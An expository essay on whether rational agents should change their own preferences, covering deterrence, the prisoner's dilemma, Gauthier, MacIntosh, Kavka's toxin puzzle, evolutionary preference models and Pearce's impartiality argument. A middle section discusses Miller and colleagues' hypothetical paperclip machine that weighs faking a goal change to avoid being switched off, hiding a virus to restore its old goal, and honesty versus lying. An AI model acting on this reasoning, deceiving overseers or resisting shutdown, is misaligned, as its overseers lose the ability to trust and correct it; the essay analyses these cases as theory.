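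The case is weaker if an attack is unlikely anyway. Because retaliation doubles the deaths, the new preference must cut the chance of an attack by more than half to reduce expected deaths. If the government could deter the hostile power equally well by bluffing about being vengeful, expected deaths would fall further, to half a million. So it has a reason to change its preferences only if others can tell a real change from a fake one.

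### Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for confessing. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing as defecting. The table gives Ann's utility first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

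If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, and so does he. They both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Ann and Ben needn't be selfish for this to happen, since two altruists with different causes could face the same payoffs.

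*Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991) adds a step before the choice, in which Ann and Ben can each alter their own character and inspect the other's. They still choose separately, and neither choice affects the other. If Ben will cooperate only with someone who would cooperate with him, Ann can't get 5 from him, but she may be able to get 3.

### Gauthier's conditional cooperators

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argued that Ann should adopt a disposition to cooperate with people who share it and defect against everyone else. He called someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser. A straightforward maximiser takes whichever action is best for her, given what others do. If everyone can tell with certainty which disposition others have, two constrained maximisers get 3 each when they meet, while a straightforward maximiser gets only 1 against either type. Ann therefore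 does better by adopting the disposition. Gauthier added that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. On his view, Ann should cooperate with Ben even though defecting would bring her 5, and for the same reason the government should retaliate if its threat fails.

Real people can't read each other perfectly. Gauthier described them as "translucent", somewhere between transparent and opaque. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a fellow cooperator and suffers for it. In all other meetings, both sides defect and get 1. With the payoffs above, the expected utilities are:

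- Constrained maximiser: 1 + r × p × (3 − 1) − (1 − r) × q × (1 − 0)
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + r × q × (5 − 1)

The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

| Proportion of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who have a 0.8 chance of recognising one another (p) and a 0.2 chance of being fooled by the others (q). Their expected payoff is 1.7, and the others' is 1.4. If q rises to 0.4, their expected payoff falls to 1.6 and the others' rises to 1.8. Even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, the disposition is advantageous only if p is more than twice q.

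The condition ignores accidental exploitation, in which Ben recognises Ann as a cooperator but she fails to recognise him and so exploits him. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for this, but still finds it defective. He says one could argue that it applies only to one person entering a population of simple rule-followers. The condition does treat r as fixed, whereas if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices. When p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the disposition benefits a person only if more than 20% of people have it. If everyone expects fewer than that to adopt it, nobody has a reason to, and their expectation comes true.

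MacIntosh's objection applies even when people can read each other perfectly. Suppose Ben has made his choice and Ann hasn't. Her disposition can no longer influence him and would only make her cooperate. If he has cooperated, she would get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Gauthier recommended the disposition because she would gain more by adopting it, but by that standard she should now replace it with a disposition to defect. Ben can foresee this, so he won't cooperate. Ann could reassure him by making her disposition irrevocable. But then, MacIntosh says, she would cooperate because she couldn't help it, which doesn't make cooperating rational.

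Gauthier could answer that Ann should pick the best disposition for the whole encounter and not reopen the question halfway, which is how Gallow's "resolute" agent plans. MacIntosh replies that a rational agent keeps responding to changes in its circumstances, and that the best disposition for the rest of the encounter is now the disposition to defect. Gauthier seems to need a separate argument for applying his test only once. People who never reopen the question do better than people who do. That is a reason to become such a person, but it doesn't settle whether Ann has a reason to give up 2 units of utility once Ben has chosen.

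### New preferences for old

MacIntosh recommends the same actions as Gauthier but keeps the standard view that a rational choice is the one that best satisfies the agent's preferences at the time of choosing. Ann should therefore replace her preferences. She uses the old ones to decide which new ones to acquire, and the new ones to decide what to do, so when she cooperates she is doing what she most wants to do.

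The government acquires its new preference in order to prevent an attack, but it has to want retaliation for its own sake. If it wanted retaliation only to prevent an attack, it would stop wanting it as soon as an attack came, and the hostile power could predict this.

MacIntosh also thinks an agent should change its preferences no more than the situation requires, so the government shouldn't come to enjoy killing. It should still want to minimise deaths, except after an attack by someone whom its readiness to retaliate could have deterred. If it learns that the attackers could not have been deterred because they had already made their decision irreversible, it will not want to retaliate.

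In the prisoner's dilemma, it is harder to say what the new preferences should be. Ann and Ben could each rank mutual cooperation first, valuing it at 5 and exploiting the other at 3. If Ann thinks Ben will cooperate with probability x, cooperating is now worth 5x to her and defecting is worth 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. She should cooperate only if x is above 1/3. The new preferences don't guarantee that it will be, because Ben's choice depends in the same way on what he expects of her. If each expects the other to defect, they could still both defect.

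Ann and Ben might instead each decide to want to cooperate with anyone who wants to cooperate with them. But then Ann's preference depends on Ben's, and his depends on hers, so neither has a definite preference yet.

In MacIntosh's solution, Ann's new preferences depend on the other person's preferences. She comes to want, for its own sake, to cooperate with people whose preferences are like her new ones. She still wants to defect against those who always defect, those who always cooperate, and anyone she knows is likely to defect this time. If Ben has made the same change, she can see that he has, and she would rather cooperate with him than exploit him. The exception for likely defectors protects her if Ben turns out to be irrational, but it also seems to bring back part of the earlier problem, because if each suspected that the other was about to defect, both would defect and both suspicions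 would be right.

According to MacIntosh, Ann has no reason to acquire a preference just because she is certain to satisfy it, since she isn't trying to accumulate utility. She judges new preferences by how much they would help bring about what she wants now, so a passion for defecting would be no use to her, even though she could always satisfy it. The paperclip machine turned down five million points for thumbtacks for the same reason.

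### Rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has no reason to carry them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

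Gregory Kavka and David Lewis said much the same about deterrence. It might be rational for the government to make sure that it would retaliate, but retaliating would still be irrational. On Kavka's view, it could hand the decision to a machine or to someone who already wanted revenge. It could also arrange to alter itself, and MacIntosh describes three forms of this that Kavka regards as corruption:

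- The government acquires a tendency to act against its own preferences.
- It acquires a wish to retaliate that conflicts with the rest of its preferences, and a tendency to act on that wish.
- It revises its preferences or beliefs so thoroughly that, all things considered, it would rather retaliate.

MacIntosh agrees about the first two, and about the third if the government adopts false beliefs because they are useful. But if the government changes only its preferences and they remain consistent, he asks by what standard it has become irrational. The only standard available is its old preferences, and changing them was rational by that standard.

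Kavka could reply that the old preferences recommended becoming ready to retaliate and still condemn retaliating, just as the man with the safe can be glad that he took the drug and sorry for what he did afterwards. This is consistent, but decision theory goes by the agent's preferences at the time, so MacIntosh is right about a government whose preferences have really changed. Its retaliation would be means-rational, as Gandhi's murders would be after he took the original pill. Someone with a value-based view of reasons would say that a government that kills 50 million people for nothing has gone wrong, whatever it now wants.

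MacIntosh also claims less than Gauthier did. Gauthier hoped to show that Ann should cooperate even while she prefers to exploit Ben, whereas MacIntosh shows only that she should stop preferring it. His argument therefore gives her no reason to cooperate if she still has her old preferences when she chooses.

### Wanting to drink the toxin

Kavka devised a puzzle that tests whether people can change their preferences because doing so would benefit them. A billionaire will give you a million dollars tonight if you intend by then to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a while. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. Once the money is yours, you will have no reason to drink, and because you know this now, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

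MacIntosh thinks an ideally rational person would come to want to drink this glass of toxin, and would then collect the money and drink the toxin. Her preferences would change as soon as she saw the advantage, much as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence. The comparison seems to count against him. A cash prize for believing that it is raining is not evidence of rain, and a reasonable person couldn't form the belief just because of the prize. Likewise, the billionaire's money makes it useful to want the toxin without making the toxin any more appealing. MacIntosh replies that adopting a belief for money breaks the rules of evidence, but no rule forbids adopting a preference for money. Even if this is true, it shows only that such a preference would be permissible, not that seeing the advantage would produce it.

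In a later paper, *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) assumes only that a rational person's values respond to reasons. He leaves open how they do so, and doesn't assume that people can acquire values simply by choosing to. His argument doesn't require the change to be instant either. An agent might change its values by taking a pill, undergoing hypnosis or keeping different company, and should then include the drawbacks of doing so in its calculation. MacIntosh says that people who can't change at all have an excuse, but that they shouldn't make commitments that depend on getting the million dollars.

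### How far the claim goes

In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), MacIntosh makes the general claim that an agent's preferences are rational only if no others would do more to bring about what the agent now wants. In his example, you want as many marbles as possible and have none. The owner of a large collection is tired of guarding it and will give you five if you come to want exactly five. Otherwise you get nothing, so you should change your preference. In a harsher version, the owner will give you five only if you come to hate marbles. MacIntosh thinks you should change here too, although you will end up with five marbles you don't want.

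One objection is that you would be planning to be frustrated later. MacIntosh answers that a rational agent aims at what it wants now, which need not include being satisfied later. People buy life insurance because they want their families to be secure, even though they won't be there to enjoy it. The realistic chess program also evaluates its future by its current goals. But MacIntosh's answer fails if you want to enjoy the marbles rather than just have them, because you won't enjoy them once you hate them.

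Some agents also care about which preferences they have. If the members of the government want above all never to become people who would take revenge, the change would defeat their strongest preference, and MacIntosh agrees that they shouldn't make it. His claim is therefore about all of an agent's preferences taken together. An agent might gain paperclips from a change, but the loss of something else it wants could outweigh that gain.

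Most of the time nobody else reacts to what an agent wants, and in those cases MacIntosh says the agent should keep its preferences, for the usual reason. The philosopher David Schmidtz offers a possible exception. A man who wants only to survive grows bored and careless, so he acquires a desire to raise children, which gives him another reason to look after himself. MacIntosh replies that this helps only because the man is irrational to be bored by the one thing he cares about. MacIntosh may be right, but many people do get bored in this way, so they may have more occasions to change their preferences than an ideal agent would.

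MacIntosh also discusses whether someone who changes this much is still the same person. He imagines Christ acquiring the values of Dr Strangelove to deter an attack. He thinks people remain themselves when their earlier values give them reasons for the change, but might not if someone altered their brains by force. The government's plan doesn't depend on whether its members remain the same people, since fewer people would die either way. The question matters more in the marbles case, because the agent has to still exist to have any marbles.

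### Changing back

After Ben has cooperated, Ann's new preferences give her no reason to restore the old ones and take the 5. She would rather cooperate with him, and her old preferences would lead her to exploit him. She keeps her new preferences for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. This stability is MacIntosh's main advantage over Gauthier, whose cooperator still wants to defect when the time comes.

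But Ann chose the change based on her old preferences, and a temporary change would have satisfied those better. If she could take a pill that wore off just after Ben had made his choice, she would get 5. If Ben could see when it would wear off, he would refuse to cooperate, so she would need a lasting change to get even 3. How long her new preferences should last therefore depends on how well Ben can predict when she will change back.

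Even a lasting change may be followed by another. MacIntosh accepts that if someone who has come to want no marbles later meets a person who will stop giving her marbles only if she comes to want them, she should change again. A series of such offers could take an agent far from its original goals, as the pills did with Gandhi.

### Promises that bind

Ann and Ben could also sign a contract that penalizes defection by f units of utility. Defecting then yields 5 − f against a cooperator and 1 − f against a defector, while cooperating yields 3 and 0. If f is more than 2, each should cooperate whatever the other does. With a penalty of 2.5, for example, defecting yields 2.5 instead of 3, or −1.5 instead of 0. They both cooperate and get 3, without changing what they fundamentally want.

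Someone has to enforce the contract. A promise alone doesn't change the payoffs unless Ann cares about keeping promises. If she doesn't already care, but makes herself care so that Ben will trust her, she is following MacIntosh's advice.

The government could similarly build a machine that retaliates automatically and can't be switched off. If the hostile power knows about the machine, it should be deterred, and the government can still want as few deaths as possible. But the machine will do exactly what its builders specified, so it might respond to a false alarm or retaliate against attackers who could never have been deterred. A government that wanted to retaliate only in the right circumstances could look at the evidence first.

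An agent that can bind itself easily and visibly has little reason to change its terminal goals, because a commitment brings the same benefit without the risk of pursuing the wrong thing later. But an agent can't always bind itself this way. Kavka's puzzle, for example, rules out side bets that would give you a reason to drink the toxin. A commitment also replaces a new preference only if other people care about what the agent will do, rather than what it wants. The owner who wants to stop guarding the marbles should be content with an enforceable promise not to steal them, but a promise from the teenager to ignore his classmates' opinion of him would not satisfy them.

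## A paperclip maker among stronger agents

An agent can often make an enforceable promise instead of adopting a new preference, but if a machine is about to surpass its makers, there may soon be nobody who can enforce its promises. Miller and colleagues begin with a story about this problem, in which programmers build a paperclip maker less intelligent than they are, and it finds a way to improve itself. By the time they notice, it has reached roughly human level, and they worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips. They could switch it off, but owning the first such machine would make them rich and famous, so they ask it what it can do to calm their fears.

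If the programmers switch the machine off, it will make no more paperclips. It considers promising to look after them, but it would break this promise as soon as it stopped fearing them, and they can probably work that out. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips that way.

An example with invented numbers shows when this would be true. Suppose that with its original goal the machine has a 10% chance of surviving, and makes 100 units of paperclips if it does. With the new goal it has a 90% chance of surviving but makes only 50 units, because it also works for the programmers. The expected output is 0.9 × 50 = 45 units if it changes and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if it doesn't, so it should change. But if the programmers trusted it so much that it had a 95% chance of surviving unchanged, keeping its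 goal would yield an expected 95 units, and it should not change. The two options are equal when its chance of surviving unchanged is 45%. The machine scores both options in paperclips alone, as it did when it turned down the thumbtack goal.

Miller and colleagues list three conditions that they think account for most cases in which a machine would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
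2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition determines what the machine should do, and the other two describe when the first is likely to hold. If other agents could not see the new goal, they would not treat the machine better for having it.

Miller and colleagues describe a case in which the first condition would hold. A villain has a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, and he will shoot unless the machine's function changes. The machine can't satisfy him by acting as if it had a new goal, because the scanner shows him the goal itself. This case is their reply to the objection that a machine that wants paperclips could always keep its goal and just behave differently if that would produce more of them.

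They then predict what would happen in three environments:

| Environment | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The machine is by far the most powerful agent | It keeps its goal, because it needn't care how others treat it |
| A few other agents are strong enough to matter | It probably changes its goal somewhat, in ways that depend on how intelligent it is |
| Many equally capable machines compete, and falling slightly behind is fatal | Under certain conditions, it gives up almost all of its goal for one that helps it survive |

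The second prediction seems a little too confident. A machine among stronger agents still has to weigh what it would gain and lose by changing its goals, and the example of the trusting programmers shows that keeping them can be the better choice.

### Proving that the change is real

The machine would do better still by successfully faking the change. It would then have a 90% chance of surviving to make all 100 units, or an expected 90 units. If the programmers detect fakes with probability d and switch off any machine they catch, faking is worth 90 × (1 − d), which is more than 45 when d is below one half. The machine in the story considers pretending but decides that it would probably get caught.

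Observability, the degree to which others can see an agent's utility function, therefore matters to both sides. The programmers want evidence that is hard to fake, and a machine that has really changed wants to supply it. It could show them its code, or rewrite the code to make it easier for people to understand. Machines that wanted to keep their other secrets could all let a program read their code and report only their utility functions. An agent's behaviour also reveals its goals, unless it acts at random or is willing to set back its own interests. Miller and colleagues suggest that even a machine that dominated the earth might consider, when deciding how to treat life here, what its conduct would reveal to powerful agents it met later elsewhere in the universe.

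A real change can also be temporary. The machine might hide a virus near its code that will restore the old goal once the danger has passed, like the pill that would wear off after Ben had cooperated. After the change, the machine won't want its old goal back, so it will search for such a virus. It can't rely on its memory of whether it planted one, because its earlier self might have falsified that memory. The possibility of a virus makes the change less valuable, because the search uses up resources and other agents will trust the machine less if they suspect a virus.

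Once machines can prove their honesty, a machine that refuses looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that people could cast on themselves and that everyone would know forced them to tell the truth. Anyone who didn't cast it before a first date or a criminal trial would seem to have something to hide.

Even so, a machine might not want to make itself completely honest. Suppose it is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if he can't tell which it is, he will only raid the fields. A machine that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so if it says nothing, the attacker will know the castle is weak. If destruction means a loss of 100 and a raid means a loss of 20, the honest machine loses 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, while a machine that everyone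 knows to be a liar loses 20. Honesty would be better only if the loss from a raid were more than 50.

### Blackmail

An agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy 30 units of paperclips unless the machine hands over 10. An ordinary paperclip maker that believes the threat will hand over the 10. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could protect itself by visibly changing its utility function to include an enormous penalty for giving in. It would then refuse, and a blackmailer who could see the change would have no reason to threaten it.

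But a blackmailer can also rewrite itself, so that it always carries out its threats. If it meets the machine after the machine has rewritten itself never to pay, the blackmailer carries out its threat and the machine loses 30 units. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem in a negotiation over $100. An agent that can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will fail to agree and get nothing.

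The machine would also need a definition of blackmail. Someone who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who holds out for $50 doesn't, and neither does a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. If the definition is too broad, the machine won't be able to buy anything or bribe some of its enemies to become allies.

In Pascal's mugging, someone makes an enormous threat that is almost certainly empty. Suppose a stranger claims to control the universe and says he will destroy 10²⁰ paperclips unless the machine gives him a thousand. If the machine thinks there is a 10⁻¹² chance that he can and will do it, the expected loss from refusing is 10⁸ paperclips, so it hands over the thousand. The machine could publicly rewrite itself to value revenge on muggers, or to ignore improbable disasters when someone uses them as threats. By its present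 goal, ignoring a threat already made looks like a mistake, but a reputation for ignoring threats might deter muggers.

Miller and colleagues also suggest that a paperclip maker expecting to meet hostile agents could exploit them by visibly coming to hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these would count as much as any others toward its original goal. The trick works only if the enemies see the new goal but don't work out why the machine adopted it.

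Threats can also move an agent away from its goal in stages. Suppose the paperclip maker has allied itself with a thumbtack maker, and each now gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave them with 60 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks, while submitting would mean no paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. By their shared goal, war is worth 60 and submitting is worth 100, so they submit. The former paperclip maker agreed to both changes, but it now wants no paperclips to exist.

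It could have prevented this by making its first rewrite forbid any later change that would leave it worse off by its original goal. Miller and colleagues think a machine might always do this. They add that other agents will trust a machine less if its earlier goals have made its present one easier to change. The thumbtack maker, for instance, would want to know that its ally couldn't easily stop valuing thumbtacks in the next rewrite.

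### Strong and weak orthogonality

According to Miller and colleagues, such cases bear on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which they think is ambiguous. They separate two versions:

- **Weak orthogonality:** for almost any combination of intelligence and final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible.
- **Strong orthogonality:** in any environment, almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is compatible.

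They accept the weak orthogonality thesis and offer their cases as counterexamples to the strong one. A brilliant paperclip maker could exist where nobody could threaten it. Among strong rivals, it would see reasons to change its goal that a less intelligent machine would miss, so a highly intelligent machine would tend not to keep a pure paperclip goal. They grant that the same cases could count against goal preservation instead, but prefer to use them against orthogonality because whether the machine changes its goal usually depends on how intelligent it is.

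Bostrom could accept all of this, because his thesis is only about which minds are possible. The cases suggest only that a very intelligent paperclip maker wouldn't keep its goal for long among strong rivals, so "compatible" in the strong thesis has to mean something like "stable together". The cases are a better objection to anyone who expects a machine's goals to stay the same however other agents treat it.

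Miller and colleagues say that their analysis does not weaken arguments about the dangers of AI. The machine in the story spares people because it once had to win their trust. If it had surpassed its makers before they noticed, it would not have had that reason to spare them.

### Preferences that spread by success

In the harshest environment, machines that fail to adapt die, so the survivors may have suitable goals even if none of them chose its goals well. Economists study a similar process in people using the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys the work that followed.

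In a typical model, members of a large population play a game in random pairs. Each player does what is best by her own preferences, but how far those preferences spread, through children or imitators, depends on her material payoff, such as food or money. A preference is stable if rare newcomers with different preferences earn less than the residents who hold it. The standard of comparison is *Homo oeconomicus*, who wants only to maximise his own material payoff.

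Suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and his victim nothing. A population of *Homo oeconomicus* defects and earns 1 each. A few newcomers arrive who value mutual cooperation at 7, more than the 4 they could get by exploiting a cooperator. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, the newcomers can cooperate with one another and defect against the rest. When they make up 1% of the population, they earn 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.01 on average. The residents still earn 1, so the newcomers spread. (They could also distrust one another and defect, in which case they would do no better than the residents.)

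Alger and Weibull report that *Homo oeconomicus* is unstable in virtually all games when preferences are visible. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that, when preferences are visible in two-player games with finitely many options, only efficient behaviour can be stable. Efficient behaviour is whatever gives the highest payoff when everyone does it.

Visible preferences don't always make people kinder, though. In a game called hawk-dove, two doves get 2 each, a hawk gets 4 against a dove, which gets nothing, and two hawks fight and lose 1 each. Two *Homo oeconomicus* players each play hawk two thirds of the time and earn 2/3 on average. But if one of them can see that his opponent will always play hawk, his best reply is dove, so the committed hawk gets 4. Committed hawks therefore spread until they make up 10/13 of the population, or about 77%. At that point both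 types earn 2/13 on average, down from 2/3 when everyone was *Homo oeconomicus*.

In a third game, whether players become altruistic or spiteful depends on a single number, c. Each player chooses how much effort x to put in and earns (b − x)x + cxy, where y is the other's effort, b is a positive constant and c lies between −1 and 1. Each player's effort helps the other if c is positive and harms the other if c is negative. When players can see each other's preferences, the stable type gives a weight of 1 − c/2 to its own payoff and c/2 to the other player's. With c at 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so players are somewhat altruistic. With c at −0.5, they are 1.25 and −0.25, so players are spiteful. The altruist does well because her extra effort leads her partner to put in more. The spiteful player also puts in more effort than a selfish one would, but this leads her opponent to put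 in less, which does her less harm.

### Hidden preferences

These results mostly disappear when players can't see each other's preferences. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, explains that others then treat you the same whatever you want, so you can only lose by wanting anything other than the highest material payoff. Alger and Weibull confirm this for large populations with random pairing, where *Homo oeconomicus* is stable against every type that behaves differently.

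Samuelson thinks the main difficulty with the approach is its assumption that others can see an agent's preferences. If cooperative preferences have become common because they are visible, an impostor who shows the same signs but cares only about material payoff would do even better. Evolution would tend to produce such impostors, so a proper model has to let the signs evolve along with the preferences. The paperclip maker has the same incentive to fake its new goal. A machine that can let others inspect its code may be harder to imitate than a person with an honest face, but how much harder depends on how well the inspectors understand the code.

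Dekel and his colleagues found that even a very rare signal can upset otherwise stable behaviour if it fully reveals an opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that an almost uninformative signal can't upset a strict equilibrium, where anyone who deviates does worse, however often the signal appears. This suggests that occasional thorough inspections might affect which goals survive more than constant vague hints would.

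A third party can also do the inspecting. Güth (2016), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, argues that trustworthiness survives in large online markets only if it can be detected, and that this creates an opening for organisations like eBay that track people's behaviour. Such records would be less reliable for machines that can rewrite themselves, because good conduct under an old goal is weak evidence about the new one.

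In small groups, a preference that makes its holders turn down gains can spread even when nobody can see who has it. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) studies a game in which one player divides a cake of size 2. She can offer the other player either half or 0.1. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Selfish players accept any offer, while vengeful ones refuse the small one.

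Suppose a group of ten has one vengeful member, and each person makes one offer to each of the others. With so few vengeful people, everyone makes the small offer. If all ten were selfish, each would earn 9 × 1.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 18. The vengeful member turns down nine offers of 0.1 and earns 17.1. Each of the others loses the 1.9 they would have kept from their offer to her, so they earn 16.1. She earns less than she would if she were selfish, but more than anyone else in the group, so her preference spreads. In a group of thirty, she would earn 55.1 and the others 56.1, so her preference would die out. With these numbers, the preference has an advantage only in groups of fewer than twenty.

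This example shows how selection differs from choice. If the vengeful member had started out wanting only cake and could have chosen her preferences in advance, she would have stayed selfish, because 18 is more than 17.1. Selection still favours the vengeful preference, because it depends on how she does relative to her neighbours rather than on what she might have had. The paperclip maker, by contrast, makes its first change because it expects more paperclips. It has no reason to make a change that gains nothing by its own standard, even one that would put it ahead of its rivals. Selection requires no foresight, but it does require differences between agents and some way for the successful ones to multiply or the others to disappear. A world with only a few long-lived machines might not provide this.

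### Would the machines become alike?

Miller and colleagues define their harshest environment by four features:

- Many machines compete for the resources they need to survive.
- Any machine that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- They all have access to the same technology.
- They don't coordinate to limit the competition.

In their example, the machines are paired at random every day to play a game like the prisoner's dilemma. They can reliably cooperate only by showing each other that their goals commit them to cooperating. Let p be the share of its utility function that a machine devotes to influencing others in this way. The higher its p, the more resources it gets. If most machines have a p of 0.5, one with 0.51 will be a slightly more attractive ally and will outcompete them, until another reaches 0.52. This continues until p approaches 1, much as competition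 between firms drives their profits towards zero. The machines would all be better off if they could agree on a maximum p, but each would fear that another was secretly exceeding it to please a neighbour.

Miller and colleagues stress that even if p rises this far, it is only possible that the machines would end up with the same utility function. The best goal near a black hole might differ from the best one in the space between galaxies. The best goal may also depend on what the other machines want, as in the hawk-dove game, where two types can persist side by side. And if similar goals made it easier for the machines to cooperate, they might start to coordinate, which would remove the fourth feature.

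The economic models give further reasons for doubt. Competition favours altruism in some games and spite in others, so machines that mostly played different games would come to want different things. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete unless it lets preferences influence who is matched with whom. If machines could choose their allies instead of meeting them by chance, those with similar goals might form separate groups, each group with its own goals.

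Competition also doesn't favour one goal over another when both lead to the same behaviour. Alger and Weibull give an example in which two players earn 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. In a population that already plays *a*, someone devoted to *a* for its own sake earns as much as someone who only wants the payoff, so neither can displace the other. Likewise, if goals were hidden, a patient paperclip maker that spent a billion years accumulating resources could look like a machine that wanted only to survive. Their goals would have to become similar only if other agents could tell the two apart and treated them differently.

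Miller and colleagues doubt that the weight on paperclips would ever fall to zero, because the original machine would probably have required every later change to increase the expected number of paperclips. This is hard to reconcile with their second feature. A machine that devotes even 1% of its goal to paperclips is slightly less competitive than one that devotes nothing to them, so it should die. If the competition is mild enough for it to survive, a machine that started out wanting thumbtacks can also keep 1% for thumbtacks, and the two machines will still have different goals.

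## Jane and Jill: must a rational agent count everyone's preferences equally?

The paperclip maker gave weight to its programmers' wishes because it expected to make more paperclips that way. Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that a rational agent must give weight to what others want even when it gains nothing from it. David Pearce, a philosopher who hopes biotechnology will end suffering in all animals, defended this claim on the forum LessWrong, in comments on the decision theory primer that crazy88 co-wrote. HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects his side of the exchange.

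The primer illustrates one rule of choice with Jane, who is ordering at a restaurant she doesn't know. The monkfish will be delicious if the chef is good and terrible if he isn't. The hamburger will be edible either way, and if she orders no main course she will go hungry. Whatever the chef is like, the hamburger is better for her than nothing, so she shouldn't skip the main course. Pearce objected that Jane isn't rational, because she has ignored the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. He contrasted her with Jill, who weighs the preferences of everyone her choice affects before she acts.

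Suppose Jane prefers a hamburger to a veggie burger by 2 units, a cow prefers to go on living by 5,000 units, and one cow makes 1,000 hamburgers. Each hamburger then accounts for 5 units of a cow's preference on average, so Jill orders the veggie burger. If she preferred hamburgers by 6 units, she would order one. The example assumes that we can measure Jill's preferences and the cow's on a common scale, which their utility functions alone don't provide. Pearce wants to give equal weight to equally strong preferences, not to every creature. He thinks the interests of a cow, a pig or a human always outweigh those of a mosquito.

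### Pearce's argument

Pearce made his case in scattered replies to other people, but it amounts to something like this:

1. An ideally rational agent has an accurate picture of the world, which includes what the world is like for everyone else in it.
2. In an accurate picture, nobody's point of view is special. Each of us seems to be at the centre of things only because we have direct access to no experiences but our own.
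3. An agent that gives a preference less weight because it is someone else's treats its own point of view as special.
4. So an ideally rational agent gives equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them.

He compares Jane's outlook to geocentrism. The earth seems to stand still at the centre of the universe because we are standing on it, and astronomers had to learn to correct for that. He thinks evolution gave us a similar illusion about ourselves because the illusion helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and that a theory of ideal choice should correct for it too.

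Pearce doesn't think the argument requires objective moral facts. In one of his examples, Jane and Jill both own slaves, want a comfortable life and deny that there are any moral facts. Both know that their slaves want to be free more than they themselves want to be comfortable. Jill frees hers, while Jane keeps hers because she can feel her own preference but not theirs. Pearce thinks Jane mistakes a limit on what she can perceive for a fact about what matters.

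### Being at the centre

Several commenters replied that being at the centre of one's own perspective is a fact, not an illusion. A robot is at the centre of its perspective too, because that is where its sensors are. Even the most altruistic person sees everything through her own eyes. A photograph of a street isn't an illusion just because it leaves out what is behind the camera.

Pearce answered that people rarely believe outright that they are the centre of the universe, but often behave as if they did. This is surely true of many people, and it matters when it distorts their beliefs. If Jane thinks that cows hardly mind being slaughtered, but only because she has never had to imagine it vividly, she has made a mistake. She could correct it by learning more about cows, and decision theorists would agree that she should.

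But the slave-owning Jane has made no such mistake. Pearce tells us that she knows her slaves' preference is stronger than her own. She just cares more about hers. "Treating one's own point of view as special" could mean believing that it has some special status in the universe, or caring more about what one wants. Step 2 rules out only the belief, so Jane can accept step 2 and still care more about her own preference. The dispute therefore depends on step 3, and on whether caring more about one's own preferences is an error of any kind.

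Commenters who thought it wasn't an error mostly took the Humean view that rationality is only about choosing means to one's goals. One said that if he chose to favour some preferences over others, he might be a bastard but he wouldn't be irrational. Pearce protested that this view builds a bias into the definition of rationality. The definition doesn't seem biased, because Jill also counts as rational under it. She and Jane would use the same methods to weigh evidence and compare plans, and would differ only in their goals.

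Another commenter objected that an agent can act only where it is, since it knows less about distant places and its help loses value on the way. This is true, but it doesn't count against Pearce, because distance changes what an agent can achieve for people without changing how much weight they get. Suppose Jill has $10 to give away. All of it would reach her neighbour, but only $6 would reach a stranger abroad. If the two are equally poor, she should help the neighbour, although she cares about them equally. If each dollar would do the stranger twice as much good, sending the money is worth 6 × 2 = 12 and giving it to the neighbour is worth 10, so she should send it. Pearce says she can leave out anyone so far away that nothing she does could ever reach them.

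### Sidgwick's two axioms

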